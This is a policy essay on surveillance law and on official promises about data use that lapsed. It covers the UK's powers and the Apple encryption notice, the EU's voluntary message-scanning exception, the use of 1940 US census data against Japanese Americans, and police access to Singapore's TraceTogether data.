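No federal law in 2026 requires makers of phones or messaging apps to keep a way in for the government. CALEA's clause on encryption is still in force, and bills to require access, such as the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act of 2020, never reached a vote. Official advice changed after the Salt Typhoon hacks. In December 2024 CISA told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, and in 2025 the American government objected when Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide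 access. The FBI still asks for what it calls "responsibly managed" encryption, which the company can undo when it receives a warrant.

Some of the pressure has moved to the states, where officials usually cite child safety. Whittaker describes a motion that Nevada's attorney general filed in February 2024 to stop Meta from offering end-to-end encryption on Messenger to minors in the state. The judge refused to grant it immediately, but the case continued. A state that won such a case would not need a key or a chip, because the company would have to leave those users' messages readable.

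## Britain's surveillance laws: from council snooping to the secret order to Apple

British ministers can order a company to keep its customers' data readable and forbid it to tell anyone about the order. The FBI asked Congress for this power in 1997 and never got it. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 shaped the modern system.

### The 2000 act and its growing list

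The home secretary, Jack Straw, presented RIPA as a way to regulate what the police and intelligence agencies already did, mainly against terrorism and serious crime. The act matched that description for its most intrusive power, intercepting messages. A minister normally had to sign each warrant, on grounds of national security, serious crime or the country's economic well-being.

The act set much looser conditions for two lesser powers. One was "directed surveillance", which means secretly watching someone outside their home, for example by following them. The other was obtaining communications data, the British term for metadata. The act allowed both for preventing or detecting any crime, however minor, and for purposes such as public health and tax collection. An official inside the body that wanted to use the power gave the approval.

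Ministers could add to the list of bodies that had these powers without passing a new act. By 2009 the text of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (2000) included notes of the additions, among them the police force that guards civil nuclear sites. The most ambitious attempt was a draft order on communications data in June 2002. It named 24 kinds of public body, but Statewatch's *UK order allowing extensive surveillance* counted 1,039 authorities within them, all of which could have approved their own requests. After protests, the Home Office postponed the vote, and the home secretary, David Blunkett, later conceded that the order had been too permissive.

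In September 2003 the government again proposed nearly the same list of bodies that could request data. FIPR, a think tank on internet policy, noted that the government had removed one department, because it could use older powers, and added three bodies. The protests did lead the government to restrict the types of data that many of the listed bodies could request.

### The family in Poole

In early 2008 Poole Borough Council wrongly suspected that Jenny Paton had lied about her address to get a child into a popular primary school. For three weeks its staff secretly tracked the family's movements and car, and examined their rubbish. Three of the five people under surveillance were children aged between 3 and 10, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010).

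Paton knew about the surveillance only because the council told her afterwards. She complained to the tribunal, a special court that hears cases about surveillance by public bodies, and in July 2010 it ruled against the council. It found that checking a suspect school application was not a proper purpose under the act, according to Panopticon's *LANDMARK IPT DECISION ON LOCAL AUTHORITY'S USE OF RIPA*. The council apologised and said it would stop using RIPA for school places, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case*. That promise covered only one council and one kind of investigation, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that the ruling might not stop other councils from following families.

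Parliament provided a general remedy in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. From 1 November that year, councils in England and Wales needed a magistrate's approval before using directed surveillance or obtaining communications data. Magistrates still approve directed surveillance, but in 2019 a new national office took over the approval of councils' requests for communications data. A separate order limited councils' directed surveillance to offences that can carry at least six months in prison, with an exception for sales of alcohol and tobacco to children. The correction lag was four years and nine months from the first day of the Poole surveillance, and was in fact longer because other councils had already used these powers against minor offences such as dog fouling.

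The remedy was also narrow. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that other public authorities could still start surveillance without a judge's approval, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Big Brother Watch demands greater transparency on use of RIPA powers*. The Independent Surveillance Review, a panel convened by the defence think tank RUSI, found that councils and other minor users together made only 1.3% of requests for communications data in 2014. JUSTICE, a legal reform group, estimated in 2011 that public bodies had taken nearly three million surveillance decisions under RIPA and that judges had approved fewer than 5,000 of them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Fundamental overhaul needed to "badly out of date" RIPA regime, says JUSTICE*. Poole became the famous case partly because the council told its target about the surveillance, which intelligence agencies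 almost never do.

### Phone records under a law from 1984

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give a phone company secret directions in the interests of national security. The section did not mention collecting data, but from at least 2001 GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, used such directions to get phone companies' records in bulk. MI5, the domestic security service, did the same from 2005. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

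Anyone reading the statutes would have looked to RIPA, which had a chapter on communications data. Americans reading Section 215 were in much the same position. Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, later wrote that only a tiny handful of ministers had known.

Theresa May, then home secretary, disclosed the collection to Parliament on 4 November 2015 while introducing a bill to continue it under a new law. The NSA ended a similar programme, its bulk collection of Americans' phone records, that same month.

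In October 2016 the tribunal ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights until the day of May's announcement, because people could not have foreseen it from the published law and outside supervision had been inadequate. The agencies were still collecting the data in bulk, but the tribunal held that this had been lawful since the announcement. In 2018 it ruled that many of GCHQ's directions had also been unlawful because ministers had let the agency choose which data the companies must supply. In 2021, after a ruling by the EU's top court, it accepted that Section 94 had also been incompatible with EU law.

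### The 2016 act: two readings

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced Section 94 with an explicit power to acquire communications data in bulk. It also set out explicit powers for bulk interception, bulk hacking and the agencies' large databases about people who are mostly of no interest to them. The Act introduced the "double lock", under which a minister decides whether to issue a warrant and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must normally approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. In an emergency the warrant can take effect without prior approval, but the commissioner must review it within days.

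Edward Snowden wrote that Britain had legalised the most extreme surveillance in the history of Western democracy. In this view, the agencies had been caught breaking the law and Parliament changed the law to suit them. The act ended no bulk powers and added a new one, which lets the government order internet companies to keep records, for up to a year, of the services each customer connects to.

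The government's supporters saw the same events as the law catching up with practice. Parliament had never debated the Section 94 collection, but it had now voted openly to allow it, subject to a judge's approval and published rules. David Anderson, the official reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined about sixty case studies in 2016 and found that bulk acquisition had been crucial in several fields. The American oversight board had found no such benefit in the NSA's phone records. Part of the difference may be that Anderson's cases covered espionage and weapons proliferation as well as terrorism, though the agencies had supplied the examples.

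The critics are right that the powers did not shrink, and the ratchet's defenders can fairly count this case as evidence, but the supporters are right that the procedure improved. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that bulk interception under RIPA had violated the convention, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised it. The double lock had closed that gap by then.

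The second lock is weaker than it sounds because the commissioner reviews the minister's reasoning instead of deciding the case afresh, and usually hears only the government's side, as FISA judges do. The commissioner also depends on what the agency discloses. In 2019 it emerged that MI5 had for years kept intercepted material in systems that broke the rules on storing and deleting it, while telling those who approved its warrants that safeguards were in place. The tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully and that the Home Office had failed to make proper enquiries.

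### What a technical capability notice does

Section 253 of the 2016 act lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep or build the ability to help with surveillance. Police or intelligence officers still need a warrant to read data, and the notice is meant to ensure that the company can comply with one.

Before giving a notice, the home secretary must consult the company and weigh the likely benefit, the cost, the number of users affected and the technical feasibility. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The company can then ask for a review, but it may not reveal the notice without permission. Regulations allow a notice to require a company to remove encryption it has applied itself, where this is "reasonably practicable". Since a 2024 amendment, a company that asks for a review must not make changes during it that would reduce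 the government's existing access.

Secrecy is the main difference between the British system and the wiretap law that Congress passed in 1994. Americans can read which capabilities phone companies must have. Britain's published law sets out what a notice to a provider may contain, but customers cannot find out whether their own provider has received one.

### Apple and the Home Office, 2025 to 2026

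Apple offers an optional iCloud setting called Advanced Data Protection, which applies end-to-end encryption to most of a user's backups and photos so that Apple cannot read them. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most of that data and can hand over readable copies in response to a warrant.

In January 2025 the home secretary gave Apple a notice covering this data for users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February. Two weeks later Apple stopped letting new users in Britain turn on the setting, and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts.

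Apple then challenged the order in the tribunal. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but on 7 April the tribunal published the names of the parties and the subject of the dispute. Privacy International and Liberty, two British campaign groups, brought their own claim with two individuals.

American officials were angry because the order reached Americans' data. An agreement between the two countries bars each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens when it requests data from companies, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced on X that Britain had agreed "to drop its mandate" for a back door into Americans' encrypted data.

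The announcement came from an American official and the British government did not confirm it, so no British minister had made a public promise that anyone could enforce. Many people nevertheless took it to mean the dispute was over. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users. That was consistent with the literal wording of Gabbard's post, which mentioned only Americans. Obama's 2013 assurance that an internet programme did not "apply to U.S. citizens" had likewise been correct about whom the NSA could target.

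Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new 'backdoor' order over Apple encryption* raised the problem that Apple may not be able to tell which users are British, since Americans live in Britain and Britons live abroad. Caroline Wilson Palow, Privacy International's legal director, argued that the new order could threaten security worldwide as much as the old one. That would be true if Apple had to build a way into a protection that the same software provides everywhere, but much less so if Apple doesn't offer the protection in Britain, as has happened so far. The harm then falls on British users, whose data is easier for both thieves and police to obtain.

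The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim on 6 October 2025, with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances". Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

### The ruling of November 2026

The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple one. The home secretary gave evidence that officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, and that a leak inquiry had identified no government source. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article on anoni.net, reports that the judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings to The Times and the Financial Times. Official confirmation would therefore tell hostile readers nothing important they did not already know. The Administrative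 Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the government had produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It agreed to keep the contents secret for now, so the reported limit to British users remains unconfirmed. A full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the first notice. Apple questions whether the 2016 act lets the government regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary. It can cite a 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against Russia, which held that an order to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked weakening encryption for every user.

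The government defended the notice in a statement to Martin (2026) for *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. It argued that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the online world is no different. It said Apple had helped police for years and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

In 1995 the FBI's director defended the American wiretap law as merely maintaining the status quo. That defence has the same difficulty here, because Apple had introduced Advanced Data Protection in Britain in early 2023, two years before the notice, so "maintaining" the old ability meant taking back a protection that customers already had. The government has a stronger argument, that a company should not settle a question of public safety alone. But that is a reason to decide the question in public, and until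 November the government would not admit that there was anything to decide.

As of 21 November 2026, new British users still could not turn the setting on. Those who already had it could apparently keep it, because Apple had set no deadline for turning it off. Apple has never publicly agreed to build a back door, but the government already has much of what it wanted, since most British accounts use the standard setting, which Apple can unlock.

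### "Technically feasible"

The Apple dispute concerned stored data, but the Online Safety Act 2023 may also let the government have messages searched. Section 121 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, send a company a "technology notice" ordering it to use approved software to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such software. Software that searches end-to-end encrypted messages has to read them before the sender's device encrypts them or after the recipient's device decrypts them. Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave Britain or be blocked there than weaken their encryption.

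On 6 September 2023, as the bill neared its final vote, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Lord Moylan, from Parkinson's own party, asked where the bill mentioned feasibility. Parkinson answered that Ofcom could not require technology that did not exist, according to *Online Safety Bill* (2023) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Moylan replied that none of this was in the bill, and the clause passed unchanged.

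The law therefore does not bind a later minister to the assurance. British courts sometimes consult a minister's words in Parliament to interpret an ambiguous statute, but a condition missing from the text does not make the statute ambiguous. Parliament knew how to write such a requirement, because the 2016 act does require the home secretary to consider technical feasibility before giving a technical capability notice.

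In *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), Ofcom says it will consider technical feasibility before issuing a notice "although not required to under the Act". This commitment is in Ofcom's own guidance, which it must take into account but can revise.

The statute contains some real safeguards. Ofcom must obtain an expert's report, warn the company, hear its objections and be satisfied that the notice is necessary and proportionate. Before ordering the use of approved software, it must also consider the risk to privacy and whether something less intrusive would work. The software must first meet accuracy standards, which gives Parkinson's assurance partial legal backing. But a minister approves those standards, and accuracy does not protect encryption. A scanner could identify illegal images almost perfectly and still read users' messages before they are sent.

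Human rights law may be a firmer limit. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that scanning notices would violate the rights to privacy and free expression, which Ofcom must respect under the Human Rights Act. No British court has tested this argument, because Ofcom has not yet issued a scanning notice.

Preparations have continued slowly. The government published the accuracy standards on 4 September 2026, nearly three years after Parkinson spoke. On 16 November Ofcom announced new child-safety rules that require large platforms to detect abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. The statute itself sets this limit, because it forbids Ofcom to recommend such scanning of private messages in its general codes of practice.

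Ofcom also said that it had no power to regulate devices, but this did not rule out scanning on people's phones. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom had left that question to Section 121. A technology notice can require a company to change the design of its service, and a messaging company could put a scanner inside its own app without anyone regulating the phone. Ofcom had not yet announced any approved software, so it could not order a company to use it.

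## The European Union's temporary message scanning, 2021 to 2028

Britain passed a law that can force messaging companies to search private messages, but nobody has used it yet. In the European Union, several large companies were already searching messages by choice, though it was unclear whether privacy law allowed this. In 2021 the EU made an exception to its privacy rules to permit the searches, and described it as temporary.

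### The exception of 2021

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. At first it covered phone companies but not internet messaging or webmail, so providers of those services could scan for images of child sexual abuse under general data protection law alone. On 21 December 2020 a new definition in EU telecoms law brought them under the directive, and they lost the legal basis for their scanning. In July 2021 the EU adopted a regulation that lifted the confidentiality rules for this one purpose, with conditions. Critics call the regulation "Chat Control".

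Providers scan in two main ways. The first finds only known images. A child-protection organisation computes a hash of each image it has verified as abuse, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can rebuild the picture. The provider then computes the hash of every picture a user sends and looks for a match. The second uses AI classifiers to find new images or grooming (an adult approaching a child for sexual abuse) by estimating how suspicious a picture or conversation is. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily.

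The lawmakers admitted in the preamble, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2021), that scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. They added that limits on privacy which "permanently" involve general monitoring interfere with the right to confidential communications. The end date of 3 August 2024 therefore made the regulation easier to defend legally as well as politically. The EU was to prepare a permanent law in the meantime, and the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed one on 11 May 2022.

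The exception lifted the ePrivacy rules, but providers still needed a legal basis for scanning under general data protection law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigns against the scanning, says in *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) that the German government advised German providers not to scan because they had no clear legal basis.

### What the 2024 extension promised

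The permanent law was not ready in time because the member governments, which meet in the Council, could not agree on a position. Parliament wanted a single extension to May 2025 and the governments wanted one to 2027. They settled on 3 April 2026 (Kroet, 2024, *Block on online child sexual abuse material extended until April 2026*). Parliament approved the extension by 469 votes to 112. Its negotiator, the German Social Democrat Birgit Sippel, said in European Interest's *Child sexual abuse online* (2024) that members had chosen a "tight deadline" to pressure the Council.

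In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1307* (2024), lawmakers called the extension "exceptional" and wrote that it "should not establish a precedent for further extensions". They also committed themselves to agreeing a permanent law soon to avoid another extension. They never wrote that the exception would end for good in April 2026, though many readers would take the preamble as a promise that it would. The binding article only gives the expiry date. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but imposes no duties of its own, so the assurance against further extensions was not binding.

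### The rejection of March 2026

On 19 December 2025, fifteen weeks before the deadline, the Commission proposed another extension, to 3 April 2028. EDRi points out that EU laws usually take at least a year to pass and presumes that the Commission created the time pressure deliberately. It offers no direct evidence, but the late proposal left time for only one political meeting between Parliament and the Council.

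Most members of Parliament were willing to let some scanning continue. On 11 March they voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* reported that they wanted it to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Talks with the Council failed a few days later. EDRi says the governments offered a little flexibility on the date and none on safeguards.

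The European People's Party (EPP), the conservative group and the largest in Parliament, then tried to get the full Parliament to adopt the Council's version anyway. Four European commissioners wrote to members in support the night before the vote. On 26 March, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Agence Europe's *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension* called the rejection definitive, and the exception expired after 3 April. Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* quoted the head of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that fights abuse images online, calling the vote "a devastating failure".

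### How absent members helped to bring it back

Under the EU treaties, the Council can still adopt its own version of a proposal that Parliament has rejected at first reading and send it back to Parliament. This happens so rarely that most people considered the proposal dead. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) reports that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, an EPP member, suggested that the governments try it. Because an expired law cannot be extended, the Council planned a formally new law with identical content, according to heise's *Partial victory with a catch*.

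The Council adopted its text on 2 July. The EPP used an urgency procedure to skip the committee stage and bring the text to a vote on 9 July, at the last session before the summer break. The rules for this second reading differ from those in March.

1. At first reading, the side with more votes wins, and an absent member has no effect.
2. At second reading, the Council's text passes unless Parliament rejects or amends it.
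3. To reject or amend it, opponents need a majority of all members, which was 360, and not just of those who vote.

An absent member therefore helped the text as much as one who voted for it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, 276 voted against rejecting it, and 112 did not vote. The opponents had 38 more votes than the supporters but fell 46 short of the 360 they needed. If the 112 had voted and split as the others did, about 370 members would have backed rejection. Absent members may not have split that way, but the summer timing probably mattered.

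Attempts to narrow the text failed for the same reason. Members voted 322 to 255 to limit scanning to specific suspects, 345 to 237 to stop searches for unknown images, and 346 to 254 to stop searches for grooming, but each fell short of the 360 votes needed. Supporters had needed a majority in March because of the sunset clause, but under the second-reading rule in July, opponents needed one instead.

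Only the protection for encryption got enough votes. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), the new law does not cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" are meant to rule out client-side scanning, in which an app checks a message on the user's phone before encrypting it. The Council accepted the change, and the exception allowing scanning has applied again since 31 July. It ends on 3 April 2028, the date the Commission originally asked for.

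The encryption clause barely restricted what providers were already doing, since they cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages on their own servers. Its value is that it blocks a future scanning method. In August, EDRi expected scanning to "likely be back soon", which suggests that at least some companies had stopped during the gap of nearly four months.

### Lost reports and false accusations

Supporters of scanning worry mainly about abuse that would go unreported without it. The Commission says reports of newly created abuse material have grown more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming twelvefold (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, 2026). Supporters also cite a Europol figure of more than 20 million reports of suspected abuse in 2024 (Kiorri and Yilmaz, *Is the EU's 'Chat Control' the end of private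 messaging in Europe?*, 2026).

These figures count reports, not children or offenders. Many reports can concern one picture, and a rise may partly reflect more scanning. By 2024 the Commission was complaining that companies' inconsistent reporting made it hard to assess the law's effect. Still, a hash match is good evidence, because someone has already confirmed what the picture shows. And Parliament's alternative, searching only suspects, can't find people the police don't yet suspect.

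EDRi argues that searching everyone's messages to catch a few criminals is disproportionate under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Opponents also object to the scanning's errors. Suppose a classifier scans a billion messages, of which 1,000 are abusive. If it catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags one innocent message in 100,000, it also flags about 10,000 innocent ones, and more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem.

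The law partly addresses the problem of errors by requiring a person to confirm suspected new images and grooming before the provider reports them. This should protect many people from a false report to the police, but it also means that a stranger at the company may look at their family photos or read their conversations. Errors are much less of a concern with hash matching, which is one reason Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known images.

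### The Data Retention Directive

The EU had already failed once to defend a law that monitored everyone. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, it passed the Data Retention Directive of 2006. Member states had to make phone and internet companies keep metadata on all their customers for six months to two years, for police to use against serious crime.

On 8 April 2014, eight years after the directive was adopted, the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, struck it down in Digital Rights Ireland. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to any crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve police access.

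National laws did not automatically lapse with the directive, and member states responded differently. Austria's constitutional court annulled its national law within three months. Britain, then a member, passed an emergency act that July to keep the records. In Sweden, the phone company Tele2 stopped storing the data after the ruling, and the regulator ordered it to start again. That dispute led to a second judgment in December 2016, in which the Court of Justice held that EU law also forbids national laws requiring general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime. Denmark nevertheless kept its general rules until 2022.

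In October 2020 the court relaxed its position, allowing governments to order general data retention for a limited period when they faced a serious threat to national security, and to require companies to keep internet addresses to fight serious crime. France has repeatedly renewed retention under the security exception. A ruling from the highest court reduced the power in some countries, but governments in others kept much of it for years or found a new justification.

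Opponents of scanning hope the court would treat it the way it treated data retention. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The comparison isn't exact, because retention was compulsory and covered only metadata, while scanning is the provider's choice but examines content. Germany's bar association told Reuter that the voluntary element does not make suspicionless mass surveillance lawful. Even if opponents won such a case, the history of data retention suggests it could take many years.

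### The talks on a permanent law

The Commission's 2022 proposal went much further than the temporary exception, as it would have let authorities order providers, including encrypted services, to scan messages. Parliament took a position against mass scanning in 2023. Denmark tried to revive compulsory scanning while chairing the Council in 2025, but gave up that autumn after several governments objected. In November the Council dropped compulsory orders and decided that the exception should become permanent, according to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025).

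The Council wants providers to be free to scan everybody, while Parliament wants compulsory scanning that targets suspects, covers only known images and needs a judge's approval. Three-way talks with the Commission ended without a deal on this in June and again on 29 September. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Ireland, now chairing the Council, considered bypassing the negotiators and taking the matter to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, but denied having contacted those leaders.

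Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but on 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked document with new Irish proposals. According to the German bar association, these would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from voluntary scanning, which could allow client-side scanning. If the Council got its way, the permanent law would lack the one limit that Parliament won in July. Breyer (2026), a former member of Parliament who campaigns against indiscriminate scanning, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had urged the EU to abandon it. O’Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the IWF had told the Irish government that children would be at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay".

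In 2025 the German government ruled out scanning messages without suspicion. Campaigners now accuse its interior ministry of supporting voluntary scanning of this kind in Brussels. Ministers could reply that the 2025 argument was about compulsory scanning, but that would make the promise narrower than many Germans understood it to be.

Negotiators hoped the round scheduled for 8 December would be the last. On 2 December, Reuter thought a deal was far from certain. Without one, the exception continues until April 2028.

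### A sunset clause that worked for four months

The sunset clause worked in April. The governments, the Commission and large companies all wanted the exception to continue, but it expired on schedule because most voting members thought it too broad. Unlike the lapse of Section 702 in June, the expiry took effect at once, with no transition rules to extend the old authority.

The exception's return in July is better evidence for the ratchet, but only for part of it. Almost all of the power came back, with one real limit added, so it did shrink slightly. The ratchet usually depends on crises, but there was no new emergency here, and providers had been scanning messages before the EU first regulated the practice. The exception survived because the two sides could not agree on a permanent law to replace it, and until they do, someone can argue for keeping the temporary one.

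Posner and Vermeule object that nobody has found a mechanism that lets powers grow but not shrink. The second-reading rule is a modest candidate for such a mechanism, since it let a minority of those voting restore a power that a majority had let expire. But the rule applies to every kind of EU law, so it would equally protect a privacy rule that the Council defended.

The lawmakers' written assurance in 2024 that there should be no precedent for further extensions held up poorly. A little over two years later they passed a new law that served the same purpose, although it was not formally an extension. The rule that messages are confidential has covered these services since December 2020. If the current exception runs to its end date, the rule will have applied without an exception for about 11 of its first 87 months.

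## Records given for one purpose: census, contact-tracing and tax data

Governments hold a lot of information that people gave them directly, on census forms, through health apps and in tax returns. People often have no choice about giving it, and officials encourage honest answers by promising to use it for only one purpose. But police and immigration officers want names and addresses like these when they are looking for someone.

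### The 1940 census

In 1940 American law barred the Census Bureau from revealing what any individual had told it, and President Franklin Roosevelt's proclamation assured people that answering the census could not harm them. The form recorded each person's race, and "Japanese" was one of the categories.

Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Bureau began producing tables that showed where Japanese Americans lived, some of them down to single city blocks. The army used such tables in 1942 to plan the removal of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast to camps. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, told LAist that this information "revealed no one's individual identity" but did show which blocks to go to. The tables kept to the wording of the Bureau's promise, which covered individuals, but the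 army could still find people by knocking on every door on a block.

Congress then lifted the protection for individuals as well. The historian Anderson and the statistician Seltzer traced the change to Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which set aside the confidentiality rules and let the commerce secretary hand over individual records for use in the war. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that their research also showed the Bureau had helped lobby for the act.

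For decades the Bureau admitted supplying the tables but denied passing on names. One version of this defence, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, was that Congress had suspended the secrecy rule but there was "no evidence" that anyone had released identifiable records. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson found evidence of such releases. Snopes reports that the Bureau had no record of them, but the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who could approve releases during the war, had kept the paperwork.

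In August 1943 the Secret Service was investigating reported threats to Roosevelt, including one from a man already in a mental hospital. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for a list of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the Census Bureau supplied it within seven days. The list named 79 people, according to HeraldNet, and included their addresses, ages, sex, citizenship and occupations, according to The Honolulu Advertiser.

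Seltzer thought that such a quick answer pointed to "a well-established path". That is plausible, but speed alone is weak evidence, and the researchers found no record of the Bureau releasing names of Japanese Americans elsewhere in the country. They did find that the Bureau had given the FBI information about other people from the same census, according to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked.

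The release of the 79 names was legal. People had answered the census under one law, and two years later Congress changed the rules for answers they had already given. When a legislature undoes a promise like this, the new rules can apply to data that people can no longer take back.

### Census secrecy since 1947

The wartime provision expired in 1947 and the confidentiality rules returned. In March 2000, as the Bureau was starting a new count, Prewitt apologised for its part in the removal and acknowledged that senior staff had actively cooperated. His apology, 58 years after the removal, concerned the tables. Proof that the Bureau had also handed over names appeared in 2007, 64 years after it did so.

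Congress and the courts have since protected individual answers well. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that investigators could demand a company's own copies of its census forms, and the next year Congress changed the law to protect those copies. In 1982 the court refused to let local governments see the Bureau's address lists. In 2010 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that the Patriot Act had not overridden census secrecy, so a president who wanted names today would probably need a new act of Congress, as in 1942.

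Tables of counts are still the weak point in census confidentiality. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau prepared counts of people of Arab ancestry, by city and then by postcode, for customs officials whose agency became part of the Department of Homeland Security. The privacy group EPIC obtained the records in 2004. The officials said they had wanted to know which airports needed signs in Arabic. That may well be true, but the same tables would also help someone planning raids. The Bureau responded by requiring senior staff to approve sensitive requests of this kind, which is an internal policy, not a law.

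For the 2020 census the Bureau also began adding small random errors to its published figures, because its researchers had shown that a computer could work backwards from the 2010 tables and identify about one person in six. The errors protect individuals, but they would not hide a neighbourhood where thousands of people share an ancestry.

### Singapore's one murder case

Singapore promised that only contact tracers would use TraceTogether data, but no statute backed the promise. Mothership (2021) reports that the minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, repeated it in June 2020 in a reply to a Facebook comment. By the end of that year, nearly four in five residents had the app or a token, and the government was planning to require one or the other for entry to many public places.

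When Tan revealed on 4 January 2021 that police could obtain the data, he did not say whether they had. He stressed that officials who misused it could face up to two years in prison. The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day, according to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* The Criminal Procedure Code lets an officer order the production of any computer data the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation.

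The next day Balakrishnan said that police had used the data once, in a murder investigation, Malay Mail (2021) reported. The killing took place in May 2020. If police asked for the data soon afterwards, they already had it when Balakrishnan made his promise in June.

Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the error. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) pointed out that several ministers had given blanket assurances and asked why nobody in the government had corrected them for months. One minister's lapse of memory can explain a wrong answer in Parliament, but it doesn't explain that delay, because the police knew what they had asked for and the ministry they answered to could have seen the assurances in the press.

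The government decided to keep the police's access and limit it by law. MDDI said that denying the police this data completely would not be in the public interest. Parliament passed the bill on 2 February, the day after its introduction. The bill let police use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. It also covered SafeEntry, the system that recorded visits to shops and offices, and required the government to delete the data once the systems were no longer needed.

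The correction took at most nine months, counting from the murder, compared with 33 years for SHAMROCK. But it did not restore the promise. In June 2020 the public heard that police would never see the data, and by February 2021 the law gave police a right to it in serious cases. Many people would think that exception reasonable, but the government could have asked for it before people signed up.

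Singapore closed both systems in February 2023. The health ministry said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records from the murder case, which the police would keep indefinitely in case of further legal proceedings. The ministry also kept some registration details, such as names and phone numbers, so that it could restart the systems in a new outbreak.

### Matching on the phone

Phones running TraceTogether exchanged temporary codes that only the health ministry could decrypt. When a user tested positive and uploaded the codes stored on their phone, the ministry turned them into phone numbers and called their owners. This helped tracers see who had met whom, but it also meant that someone in the government could always identify users.

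In April 2020 Apple and Google announced exposure notification, a system for public health apps that removed this step. Most phones could run it.

1. Each day the phone generates a random key and keeps it to itself.
2. From the key it calculates a series of short identifiers and broadcasts them over Bluetooth, switching to a new one every 10 to 20 minutes. Nobody can work back from an identifier to the key, or tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.
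3. Phones nearby record the identifiers they receive and delete them after 14 days.
4. A user who tests positive gets a code from the health service. If the user agrees, the phone uploads its daily keys for the past two weeks to a server.
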